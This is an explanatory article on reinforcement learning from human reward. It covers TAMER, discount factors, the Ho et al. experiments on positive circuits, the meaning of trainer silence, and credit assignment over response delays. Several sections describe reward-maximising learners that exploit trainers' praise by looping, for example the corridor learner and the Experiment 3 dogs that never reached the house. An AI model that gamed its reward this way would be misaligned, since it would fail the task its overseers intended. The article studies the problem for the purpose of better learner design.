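# Learning from human trainers who think long-term but reward the last few seconds

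## What the trainer intends and what the learner receives

In learning from human reward, a person watches a machine act and signals approval or disapproval, and a learning program changes the machine's behaviour in response. The person does not need to know how to program or do the task herself, as long as she can tell good behaviour from bad. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial, error and reward. Its particular difficulty is that a trainer normally has a distant goal in mind but gives feedback on what the machine did in the last few seconds, so the program's designer has to decide how that feedback relates to the goal.

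*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes a typical case. Bradley Knox trained Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab, using a presentation remote with one button that sent +1 and another that sent −1. Every couple of seconds, Nexi turned left, turned right, moved forward or stayed still. Using only the two buttons, Knox taught it to go up to an object on the floor, which he could move around, and stop in front of it. This took about 27 minutes of active training. He taught it four other behaviours with the same program, including keeping a conversational distance and turning its back on the object. Knox had helped to invent the method, so the case shows that a physical robot can learn this way but not how well a newcomer would do as a trainer.

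The stock example of explicit feedback is still a pair of buttons, one for "good job" and one for "bad job". Robotics researcher Kate Candon uses it in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025). She adds that people also give feedback through facial expressions, gestures, and actions such as setting aside an object the robot has just handed them.

### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is the description of the situation that the learner works from. For Nexi, it consisted of the distance and angle to the object. An *action* is something the learner can do, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. *Reward* is a number that the learner receives after acting. It can be negative, so the term also covers punishment. In most reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that computes the reward from the state and the action. *Human reward* comes from a person instead.

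A toy example helps explain the remaining terms. A corridor consists of a cell A, then a cell B, then a goal. The learner can step forward from either cell, or back from B to A. For now there is no trainer, and a programmer has set a reward of 1 for the step into the goal and 0 for every other step.

The *return* is the sum of the present reward and all future ones, with later ones usually counted for less:

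return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The learner multiplies a reward's value by the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. With γ = 1, delay makes no difference. With γ = 0, the learner maximises only the immediate reward, and researchers call it *myopic*.

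The *action value*, written Q, is the learner's expected return from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that always steps forward, a forward step from B is worth 1. A forward step from A brings no reward at once and a reward of 1 a step later, so it is worth 0.9. A step back from B leads to A, from which the learner needs two forward steps to reach the goal, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

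The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in that state. At B the policy steps forward, which is worth 1, so a step back has an advantage of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. The forward step has an advantage of zero because the policy always takes it. Advantages depend on the policy. If the learner tossed a coin at B instead of always going forward, the forward step would have an advantage of about +0.16, even though the corridor and the rewards are the same.

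*Credit assignment* means deciding which earlier behaviour a signal refers to. A learner that receives a reward of 1 at the goal still has to work out that the step from A deserves some of the credit, even though that step earned 0.

An *episodic* task ends at a goal or a failure, and nothing afterwards counts towards the attempt. A *continuing* task goes on indefinitely. The designer has some choice over which kind a task is. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) made an episodic task continuing by sending the learner back to the start whenever it reached the goal and letting it count the rewards received after each return.

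### The premise behind TAMER

The obvious way to replace the programmer's formula with a human trainer is to feed her button presses into an ordinary reinforcement learning program as if they were programmed reward. Earlier projects had done roughly this. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued for a different framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It assumes that an attentive trainer considers the long-term effects of an action, or of a short run of actions, and gives her feedback within a small window of time afterwards.

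*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) illustrated the premise with checkers. A trainer may punish a move because she knows it will turn out badly, even if it loses no piece at the time. She punishes the move promptly, but her punishment reflects how she expects it to affect the rest of the game. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) later expressed the same idea by calling each reward "a complete judgment on the quality of recent actions".

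By contrast, the programmed reward for a chess move usually carries no information about the future. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes a usual formulation in which the program receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so a brilliant move and a blunder in the opening both earn 0. The learner has to discover over many games which moves tend to lead to a win. In the corridor, the programmed reward for the first step from A is also 0, and the learner can find out that the step is worth 0.9 only by going on to the goal and working backwards. If a trainer presses the good key after that first step, the learner can tell that the step is good without first reaching the goal.

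If the premise holds, much of reinforcement learning becomes unnecessary, because the trainer has already considered the future. Her signals label recent behaviour, so the learner can use supervised learning, which means learning to predict labels from labelled examples. A TAMER program keeps a model that predicts the reward the trainer would give for any state and action. At each time step, it checks for a signal. If one has arrived, the program compares it with the prediction and adjusts the model, using a rule about reaction times to decide which moments the signal covers. Otherwise it leaves the model alone, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. In the terms above, this learner is myopic (γ = 0), which is supposed to do no harm because the trainer's signals already account for later consequences.

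Knox and Stone call programmed reward "poor yet flawless". It contains little information, but together with the rules of the environment it defines the best behaviour, so it cannot be wrong about what that is. Human reward contains much more information, but the people who give it make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Knox and colleagues objected to adding the two rewards together to get the benefits of both. They argued that this mixes two different kinds of signal and loses what is useful about human reward, which is that the learner can treat it as direct guidance on what to do. Adding them also leaves open how much weight the human reward should get.

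In 2009 experiments, nine people used two keys to train programs to play Tetris, without knowing how the programs learned. After two practice runs, their programs cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. Most of the published programs that Knox and Stone compared them with had learned nothing by that point, although the best of those went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines a game after 3,000 games or more. Human reward therefore led to faster early learning but much lower peak performance, which is what one would expect from a signal that contains a lot of information and some errors.

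This fits the premise but hardly tests it, because a badly placed piece in Tetris usually leaves an obvious gap. A trainer who judged only how the board looked at that moment would often give the same verdict as one who thought well ahead. Knox and colleagues listed the idea among several conjectures about human trainers that nobody had yet tested by experiment, though they thought the Tetris results seemed to support it.

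### Two objectives

Even a perfectly attentive trainer does not control how the program uses her signals, so in 2014 Knox and Stone distinguished the *task objective* from the *learning objective*. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, and she will ultimately judge the result by it. The learning objective is the quantity that the algorithm actually maximises. In their example, the task objective is for a robot to come to the trainer, who rewards every action that fits this aim and withholds reward from the others. The learning objective might be the sum of all the human reward that the robot can expect to receive from now on. A program can do very well on this sum while doing badly at the task.

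In the corridor, if a trainer praises each forward step, a learner that adds up her praise can keep going forward to B and back to A, earning praise on every round without ever reaching the goal.

Praising steps in the right direction is a natural way to teach, so it would be unfair to blame the trainer. A TAMER program, which does not add up future rewards, would have walked to the goal with the same praise. Trainers can follow instructions and do adapt to the program they are training, but Knox and Stone thought it unsafe to rely on this because some algorithms might not suit human trainers even after instruction and practice. They thought the designer should choose a discount factor that suits the rewards people give. This leaves most of the responsibility with the designer, who needs to know how the learner's update can differ from what the trainer intended.

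### Errors of timing, meaning and foresight

A learner that never reaches the goal may be failing for quite different reasons, and the repair for one is often useless for another.

An *error of timing* occurs when the learner credits a signal to behaviour that the trainer did not mean. Knox and colleagues described a dog owner who sees her dog staring at a cupcake and shouts "No!" She is objecting to the eating she expects to follow, not to the staring. A program that always credited a signal to whatever had just happened would learn that looking at cupcakes is bad, and might learn nothing about eating them.

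Nexi's trainer faced a more mundane version of the problem because the robot took a moment to start moving visibly after each change of action. The trainer could therefore be responding to one action when the program had already gone on to the next. Knox and colleagues dealt with this by making each action last long enough for the trainer to see it and respond. More generally, designers can address timing errors through the rule for credit assignment, which determines how far back a signal applies and whether it can also refer to something the learner is about to do.

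An *error of meaning* occurs when the learner treats a judgement of long-term worth as an immediate reward, or the reverse. For example, a driving instructor may say "bad" when her pupil takes the wrong lane well before a junction. Her judgement already takes into account the missed turn and the detour that will follow. A pupil who treated "bad" as an immediate penalty, and then added another penalty for the detour, would count the detour twice. The looping learner in the corridor makes the same kind of mistake with praise, since it treats each judgement of a step as a separate reward.

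The reverse is just as possible. A trainer might press the good key only when the learner arrives at the goal, meaning to reward the outcome. A myopic learner will then learn that stepping forward from B is good but nothing about what to do at A, for which it needed to look further ahead. The discount factor has to match what the trainer's signal means, so it can't be set once and for all. To address errors of meaning, the designer must choose both how to read the signal and which discount factor goes with that reading.

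Researchers have not agreed on how to interpret a trainer's feedback. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, considers the central theoretical contribution of this line of work to be the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. The methods covered there still interpret the feedback differently. TAMER treats it as a quantity to predict and then maximise, while others treat it as a label that marks an action right or wrong, or as an advantage, which compares the action with how the learner currently behaves. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of methods for teaching robots to handle objects, describes both the prediction of human reward and the advantage interpretation. Which interpretation is right depends on what people mean when they press the key, which researchers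 cannot determine by analysing the algorithms.

An *error of foresight* occurs when the trainer judges before the consequences that matter are visible. For example, a householder praises a plasterer for a smooth wall, and in the winter the damp comes through. Her praise refers to the wall, so its timing is fine, and the plasterer is right to take it as her full opinion of the job, but that opinion is mistaken. This error cannot occur in the corridor as described, because the trainer can see the goal from the start. If there were a locked door just beyond B, where the trainer could not see it, her praise for the step from A would be sincere but would not help the learner reach the goal.

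Better credit assignment does not correct this error, and changing the discount factor helps little, because the missing information never entered the signal. The important design choice is when the trainer judges. The designer can have her wait until the consequences show, which brings back some of the delay that TAMER was meant to avoid, or give her a way to see further ahead before she presses the key. Knox and Stone recognised this limit in their 2009 paper, where they left for later work the question of how TAMER would have to change for tasks in which a trainer cannot evaluate behaviour within a small window of time, for instance because part of the behaviour is hidden or its results come late.

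## Finding out what people mean by their rewards

To find out what people mean by their rewards, researchers have let untrained people reward a learner and recorded what they did. The main experiments date from 2006 to 2019. Their learning programs are old, but they were mostly there to give people something to teach, and the findings about how people teach should stay useful for longer.

### Teaching a robot to bake

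In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie stood in a kitchen with a shelf, a table and an oven, and could turn from one to another, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. The kitchen also had flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, which made about 10,000 states possible. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt.

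Participants could send a signal between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down. If they clicked on an object while doing so, the signal was supposed to be about that object. The instructions described all signals as feedback and said that participants could not tell the robot what to do. The robot's standard reinforcement learning program, with a discount factor of 0.75, treated every signal as reward for what had just happened. All but one participant successfully taught the robot the task.

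The clicks on objects were meant to show the experimenters what people had in mind and did not affect the learning program. Someone giving feedback only on what the robot had just done would click on the object it had just used, but eight of the 18 participants did this with fewer than half of their object signals. Thomaz and colleagues also looked at a less ambiguous case, in which the robot is facing the shelf and the bowl on it is still empty. Nobody has yet done anything with the bowl that deserves praise, so a positive signal about it makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 gave such signals about the empty bowl or tray, and in interviews many participants said they had been trying to guide the robot.

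The program could not treat a signal as a hint about what to do next, so it credited the signal to whatever the robot had just done, even though the trainer meant behaviour that had not happened yet. It is hard to tell from the kitchen task how common such timing errors are elsewhere, because telling people that a signal can be "about" an object such as the bowl practically invites them to point at things. A trainer with two plain keys has less opportunity to do so.

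### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a participant's signals in the kitchen were positive. The excess was there from the start, so the robot's improvement can't fully explain it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) reports that 16 of the 18 people gave more positive signals than negative ones in the first quarter of training, when the robot was usually at its worst.

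Knox and Stone then went back to data from their earlier experiments, in which 27 people had trained TAMER programs to play Tetris and 19 had trained them to drive a simulated car out of a valley. They added up the values of each trainer's rewards and punishments. The total reward was larger than the total punishment for 45 of the 46 trainers and equal to it for the other. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment.

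Thomaz and colleagues suggested two explanations. People may treat the learner as a social being that needs encouragement, and several participants said they expected the robot to learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, people may give up on punishment because it seems to have no effect, since a program of this kind doesn't react to it immediately. If people praise to encourage, a small amount of praise may be weak evidence that the action was right. If they stop punishing because nothing happens, the learner is partly causing the excess of praise, and a designer would get more punishment from people by making the learner visibly react to it.

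Some evidence suggests that the balance of reward and punishment depends on the learner. In another experiment, Knox and Stone had 42 people train a simulated robot to find its way through a small maze, and randomly assigned each a learner with a discount factor between 0 and 1. This time only two-thirds of the trainers gave more reward than punishment, and trainers punished relatively more as the discount factor rose. One trainer, whose learner had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "only" the punishment key worked. But learners with high discount factors also performed worse in this maze, and a robot that wanders about will get more punishment even from a trainer whose standards never change. So people do tend to reward more than they punish, but how much more depends on what they are teaching and how it behaves.

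### Payment or message

We can't tell from an excess of praise alone what the praise means. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested two hypotheses. The first is that people use reward as reinforcement, giving the learner something it wants and expecting it to behave so as to get more. The second is that people use reward as communication, expecting the learner to work out from it which behaviour they have in mind. For example, a child who gets a sweet for using the toilet could conclude that the toilet is a good way of getting sweets (reinforcement) or that using the toilet must be the right thing to do (communication).

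Some of the same researchers had already argued, in *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), that the second kind of learning works better between people. In their example, a mentor praises a student for short, clear sentences. After the student graduates, the mentor no longer reads his work, but the student keeps writing that way. If he had been writing for the praise, he should have stopped when the praise stopped. This argument is about how people ought to learn from praise and leaves open what people intend when they give it.

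To turn the two hypotheses into predictions, the 2019 paper describes a learner for each. The *reward-maximising* learner treats the trainer's signal f as ordinary reward. Its value for an action a in state s at time t is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + the largest expected value, over all policies, of (γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …)

and in every state it chooses the action with the highest Q. This is the action value from the corridor, with the trainer's signals in place of the programmer's rewards and the best available policy assumed from the next step on.

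The *action-signalling* learner treats the signals as evidence. It considers every policy π* that the trainer might be trying to teach and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × …

The first factor on the right is how plausible the policy seemed before training. Each of the other factors is the likelihood that a trainer with this policy in mind would have given the signal she gave. In Ho and colleagues' implementation, the likelihood of a signal f is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action agrees with the policy and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it does not. In each state, the learner then takes the action with the highest total probability of being the right one.

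Suppose the learner in the corridor steps forward from B and gets a signal of +1. The likelihood of that signal is about 0.88 if forward is the right action and 0.12 if it is not. If the learner began with even odds between forward and back, it is now 88% sure of forward, and after a second such signal it is 98% sure. More praise would only confirm what it already believes, so it has no reason to go back to A for more, unlike the reward-maximising learner, which collects reward again each round.

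Ho and colleagues based their test on this difference. A *positive circuit* is a loop of behaviour for which the human's rewards add up to more than zero. Trainers who use rewards as incentives for a reward maximiser should avoid creating positive circuits, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them, but trainers who use rewards to communicate need not worry about them.

### A dog on a garden path

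The task used a grid of nine tiles:

```
path     path     house
path     garden   garden
start    garden   garden
```

A virtual dog was supposed to follow the four-step path (up, up, right, right) from the start to the house and stay out of the garden. In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each saw 24 different dogs make one move apiece, covering every possible step from every tile. After each move, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through "Bad dog" (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and "Good dog!" (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

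Afterwards, participants answered questions about what the dog would like, such as whether it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Thirty-five of the 39 thought it would. Ho and colleagues used these answers to avoid deciding for themselves how much reward makes up for a punishment. They counted a loop through the garden as a positive circuit only if the participant's own answers implied that the dog would like the full sequence of rewards and punishments. A loop between two path tiles counted if both steps earned something positive. By these criteria, 36 of the 39 participants produced at least one positive circuit.

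The longest loop examined runs up, up, right, down, down, left. It follows most of the path, cuts down through the garden and returns to the start. Participants' signals for these six moves added up to +1.20 on average, so a dog could keep earning reward by repeating the loop and never get home. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), an earlier report of the same experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, only one participant's feedback looked like that of someone training a reward maximiser.

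Participants in this experiment did not praise more than they punished. Their average signal was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is consistent with the excess of praise in the kitchen, because half of the 24 moves ended on a garden tile and participants had to respond to all of them. It also shows that positive circuits, which depend on the signals around a particular loop, can arise without a general leaning towards praise. Knox and Stone had explained circuits mainly by that leaning, but their maze experiment also contains evidence that it isn't necessary. They found a positive circuit in the feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers, including half of those who had punished more than they praised.

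The slider in Experiment 1a mixed physical treatment, which affects a dog directly, with phrases like "Good dog!", which are already messages. In Experiment 1b, Ho and colleagues therefore gave 40 people a scale of physical treatment only (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a scale of words only (harsh scolding, scolding, praise, strong praise). Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second produced positive circuits. The two groups' signals did not differ measurably, so people apparently give imaginary biscuits in much the same way as they give praise.

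### Correct actions and permissible places

Ho and colleagues grouped the participants in Experiment 1a by how similarly they taught. One group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 judged where the dog ended up. They rewarded it for stepping onto a path tile, even when it was walking in the wrong direction, and punished it for stepping onto a garden tile. The other eight fitted neither group.

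Neither hypothesis had predicted the second style. Misunderstanding the task explains little of it, since 11 of the 16 people who taught this way had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching in stages, starting with "stay on the path", or may have assumed that a dog can tell path from garden and will apply a lesson about one tile to the others.

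This style would cause trouble for both learners. In the corridor, such a trainer would praise the step back from B to A because A is a good place to be. This would make the loop even more rewarding for a reward maximiser. An action-signalling learner would interpret the praise as meaning that going back from B and going forward are both correct. It couldn't tell from praise alone which the trainer wanted, because feedback can communicate something other than which action is best.

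### When the learner improves

Experiment 2a tested whether people start with generous praise and withdraw it once the learner knows what to do, which would get rid of the circuits. Thirty-seven people trained a single dog over eight "game days". The dog followed a script and improved whatever they did, although none of them rated it as completely unresponsive. It performed perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the long loop through the garden on day eight. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total. Praise for the correct steps before the last one had been falling, but only by about 0.03 a day.

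Experiment 2b gave another 41 people longer to stop praising the correct steps, with seven perfect days before the loop. Their praise fell by about 0.05 a day but was still clearly positive at the end. This time the loop earned an average of +0.19, too close to zero to count as positive. Ho and colleagues point out that other circuits may have remained, and that anyone who wanted to remove them could easily have made the loop negative. But a trainer slowly weaning a dog off treats would produce much the same decline, so of all their experiments this one gives the weakest support to the communication hypothesis.

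### When the learner exploits the praise

In Experiments 1 and 2, the dogs did not respond to the feedback, so no trainer saw the consequences of a positive circuit. In Experiment 3a, the dogs learned from every signal. Each of 180 people trained a dog for ten game days, with at most ten steps a day. One of six learning programs controlled each dog, which followed what it had learned 80% of the time and otherwise chose an action at random.

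Four of the programs maximised reward. Two were *model-free*, meaning they learned the value of each move by trial and error. The other two were *model-based*, meaning they planned using a map of the grid. Within each pair, one program started with neutral expectations, while the other started with high expectations of every move and so had a reason to try them all. The remaining two were action-signalling learners. One began by treating all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, while the other considered only the 398 policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral.

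Ho and colleagues first used simulated trainers to check that the task was teachable. A simulated trainer that rewarded only reaching the house, and punished steps backwards or into the garden, succeeded with all six programs. One that also rewarded each correct step on the way succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners. A participant who taught in the first way could therefore have trained whichever dog she got.

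The human trainers taught all six programs to stay on the path about equally well, but they could teach the whole task only to the action-signalling programs. The reward-maximising programs collected praise on the path and did not go into the house. Among these, the programs that were better at finding reward did worse at what the trainer wanted. Model-based programs did worse than model-free ones, and programs with high initial expectations did worse than neutral ones.

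The trainers did not respond by cutting the praise that kept the dogs on the path. For correct steps before the last one, they praised reward-maximising learners about as much as they praised action-signalling learners. The model-based dogs, which exploited the praise most effectively, got slightly more of it than the model-free ones.

Two more experiments, each with 180 people, had the same main result. In Experiment 3b, the dogs made no random moves, so trainers could see more clearly what the dogs had learned. Experiment 3c replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud onto a white carpet. Trainers could only praise or scold him.

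### What silence can mean

Ho and colleagues required a response to every move. When responding is optional, trainers often give no response, and the learner has to interpret the silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted 227 online training sessions by when trainers responded. In 125 of them, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and did nothing about incorrect ones. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. In only six did the trainer usually punish incorrect actions and do nothing about correct ones, and in three the trainer rarely responded at all.

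To a learner whose trainer mostly gives rewards, silence is bad news. Loftin and colleagues put this into a formula. Let μ⁺ be the probability that a trainer stays silent after an action she thinks correct, μ⁻ the probability that she stays silent after one she thinks incorrect, and ε the probability that she misjudges the action. Then

P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

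Suppose a trainer misjudges one action in five and stays silent after 10% of the actions she approves of and 90% of those she doesn't. The probability of silence is then 0.26 after a correct action and 0.74 after an incorrect one, so a learner that accounts for her habits should treat silence as fairly strong evidence of a mistake. If she stayed silent 10% of the time in both cases, the two probabilities would be equal and her silence would carry no information. TAMER doesn't update its model when no signal arrives, which is appropriate when silence is uninformative but wastes evidence in the first case.

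Two user studies in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, tested whether this helps in practice. People trained a virtual dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. Rats appeared at 12 different points, and the dog had to learn which of four directions to run in for each. One program treated each signal as a label, "correct" or "incorrect", that could be mistaken. It learned the complete behaviour in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for two programs that treated signals as numbers to maximise. The first program assumed that a trainer's silence means nothing, so its advantage didn't come from interpreting silence. Some of the advantage may have come from its using only the latest signal for each rat, which let people correct a slip, while the other two programs added up all the signals.

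In the second study, a new program worked out the trainer's habits from cases where it already knew the right answer, then used them to interpret her silences. It learned the complete behaviour in 50% of sessions, against 23% for the program that did best in the first study. All of the second study's trainers came from dog-training forums, and Loftin and colleagues think people with such experience are more likely to reward success and ignore failure. Only 71 of 126 volunteers in the first study and 26 of 43 in the second finished training even one dog. Each rat was a separate problem with no later consequences, so although the studies favour reading signals as labels, they don't test whether trainers take the future into account when giving them.

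### From circuits to communication

The title of the 2019 paper says without qualification that people teach with rewards as communication. The paper's experiments strongly support a narrower claim, that untrained people's feedback is unsuitable for a far-sighted learner that treats it as reward. Showing that people intend their rewards as communication also requires ruling out other reasons they might create positive circuits.

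Trainers may mean to provide incentives and simply be bad at it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that positive circuits are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. They take the trainers' persistence in Experiment 3 as evidence against this explanation, since someone managing incentives should notice that the dog was exploiting them. But a trainer could see that the dog was failing without realising that her praise was the cause, and she had at most 100 steps to find out.

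Other experiments suggest that trainers can adapt when the problem is easier to spot. In the kitchen, many participants stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that this did nothing. They also gave more signals per action as training went on, and some explained that they had realised their feedback was helping. Knox and Stone suspected that the trainers in their maze were adapting too. Ho and colleagues' experiment was a better test of whether people change their standards, because it compared the signals that different learners received for the same correct steps. Noticing that a click does nothing is also much easier than working out that praise for good behaviour is causing bad behaviour. People might still learn to work that out with more time or an explanation.

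The samples and tasks are also reasons for some caution. Ho and colleagues used online workers, who in the first experiments earned a dollar or two for training cartoon dogs they knew were not real. The grid was small and designed to make loops easy. None of their experiments presented the learner as a machine, and people may have habits with dogs and children that they don't have with robots. Knox and Stone's maze study reduces this last worry, because its trainers taught a simulated robot and most of them still created positive circuits. The kitchen study had only 18 participants, who rated their experience of machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not typical of the public.

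The remaining alternative, and the most important for a designer, is that trainers may think of the learner as wanting rewards but considering only immediate ones. A myopic reward maximiser does not exploit circuits, and it would learn the garden path from the same praise that fails to teach a far-sighted one. Ho and colleagues reply that most participants expected the dog to accept two scoldings for the sake of four later praises. That shows that people think dogs care about later rewards when offered them as a package, but not that people think a dog will plan a detour through the garden to get them. We therefore cannot tell from the circuits whether a trainer is sending messages or rewarding a short-sighted learner. When the trainer's signals mark the correct action in each state, an action-signalling program and a myopic one will end up with the same behaviour.

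## Crediting each reward to the right behaviour

Timing errors can occur even in the corridor. Suppose each step takes half a second, and the learner steps forward from A to B, then turns round and steps back to A. The trainer approves of the forward step and presses the good key 0.9 seconds after that step began. By then the learner is most of the way back to A, so a program that credits each signal to the action in progress will reward the step back.

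Designers can treat errors like this one as a measurement problem. They estimate a probability distribution for the trainer's response delay and use it to divide each signal among recent steps. Then they check whether the learner is picking up what the trainer meant.

### How long trainers take to respond

When Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2009, they relied on William Hockley's 1984 study of response times in visual searches instead of measuring their own trainers' delays. They assumed that no trainer can respond in less than 0.2 seconds. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the typical delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, citing Knox's doctoral thesis.

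These figures describe reaction time, but a trainer may also wait to see how an action turns out. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), people trained a program to play an Atari bowling game. They tended to give feedback only once they could see how many pins had fallen, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The delay therefore depends on the task as well as the person's reflexes, and a figure taken from the literature may be off by several seconds. It would be safer to measure the delay on the task itself, for instance by showing the trainer a recording with obvious mistakes at known times and timing her key presses.

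Some researchers look for the trainer's reaction in recordings of her brain activity instead of waiting for a key press. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews this work. When a person sees an error, the recording typically shows a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds later and a positive one at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Using these signals removes the time she needs to decide and press a key, but the program still has to allow for a delay that varies by a few tenths of a second.

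### Sharing out the credit

TAMER's rule assumes that each signal is about a single time step, although the program does not know which. Let f(x) be the probability density of the trainer's delay, so that the area under f between two times is the probability that the delay falls between them. If a step began b seconds before the signal and ended a seconds before it, the signal is about that step when the delay lies between a and b. The step's *credit* is the probability of this:

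credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

The steps follow one another without gaps, so their integrals add up to the whole area under f, which is 1. The credits therefore sum to 1, and each is a share of the signal.

For example, suppose a step lasts 150 milliseconds and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The density is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 inside that range and zero outside it. If a signal arrives just as one step ends and the next begins, the last four steps share it as follows:

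| Step | Seconds before the signal | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second newest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third newest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth newest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The newest step gets no credit because the trainer has not had time to react to it. If the signal arrived halfway through a step instead, the step in progress would get no credit and the four before it would get 0.0625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.1875.

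TAMER then compares the signal with the credit-weighted sum of its predictions for these steps and changes its model most for the steps with the most credit. If it had predicted zero for all four steps and the trainer sent +1, the predictions for the two oldest steps would rise one and a half times as much as the prediction for the second newest.

Even when the assumed delay is right, no step in this example gets more than 37.5% of the credit, so most of each signal goes to steps that the trainer did not mean. Knox and Stone accepted this because the errors are spread thinly. The program can also correct them over time if the same action occurs next to different actions. But the rule considers only timing, so it gives as much credit to a moment when nothing happened as to an equally distant moment when the learner changed course, although a trainer is probably more likely to respond to the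 change.

### A slow task and a fast one

Knox and Stone's 2009 experiments included one task where it is easy to match feedback to the right action and one where it is hard. In Tetris, the easy one, the program made less than one move a second and counted the final placement of a piece as a single action. The nine trainers could respond to each placement before the next, so the program credited each signal to the latest placement. The fast early learning described earlier came from this task. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program's play further.

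Assigning credit was hard in Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The program chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to judge actions one by one. It divided the signals using the same distribution as in the example above. Nineteen people each trained three cars, the first for practice, with 20 attempts per car. Knox and Stone compared the results with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning program that learned from a programmed penalty of 1 for each time step. They tuned one version to perform as well as possible over the first three attempts and another to perform as well as possible over 20.

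On average, the human-trained cars reached the top faster than the first version throughout. They beat the second version for about five attempts and then did about equally well. Cars trained by the best five people consistently outperformed both versions, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

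So people can train a learner that acts several times faster than they can respond. We can't tell how much the credit rule contributed, because Knox and Stone did not run the same task with a different rule. Small timing errors also often don't matter in Mountain Car. The car has to keep pushing in one direction for a while to build up speed, so a signal credited a step or two too early or too late will often still go to the same action.

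### When the assumed delay is wrong

Suppose the Mountain Car trainer actually takes 0.7 seconds to respond. The step she means to reward or punish is then the fifth newest, which gets no credit, and the whole signal goes to later steps. More training won't average out this error, because every signal is credited to steps that are too recent.

In the corridor example, the credit each step gets depends heavily on the assumed range of delays. The trainer presses the key at 0.9 seconds. The step back began 0.4 seconds earlier, and the forward step took up the half-second before that. If the designer assumes a delay of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, all the praise goes to the step back. With a range of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, each step gets half, so the praise doesn't show which is better. With 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the forward step gets two-thirds. A range that is too narrow can miss the right behaviour entirely,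 while one that is too wide usually includes it but gives some of its credit to other behaviour.

Warnell and colleagues' program for the bowling game, Deep TAMER, used a neural network to predict a trainer's signals from the game's images. Its assumption that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds was a poor one. At about 20 time steps a second, it spread each signal over some 76 steps. Nine people trained the program for 15 minutes each, and it still played at least as well as its trainer in every case and better in six.

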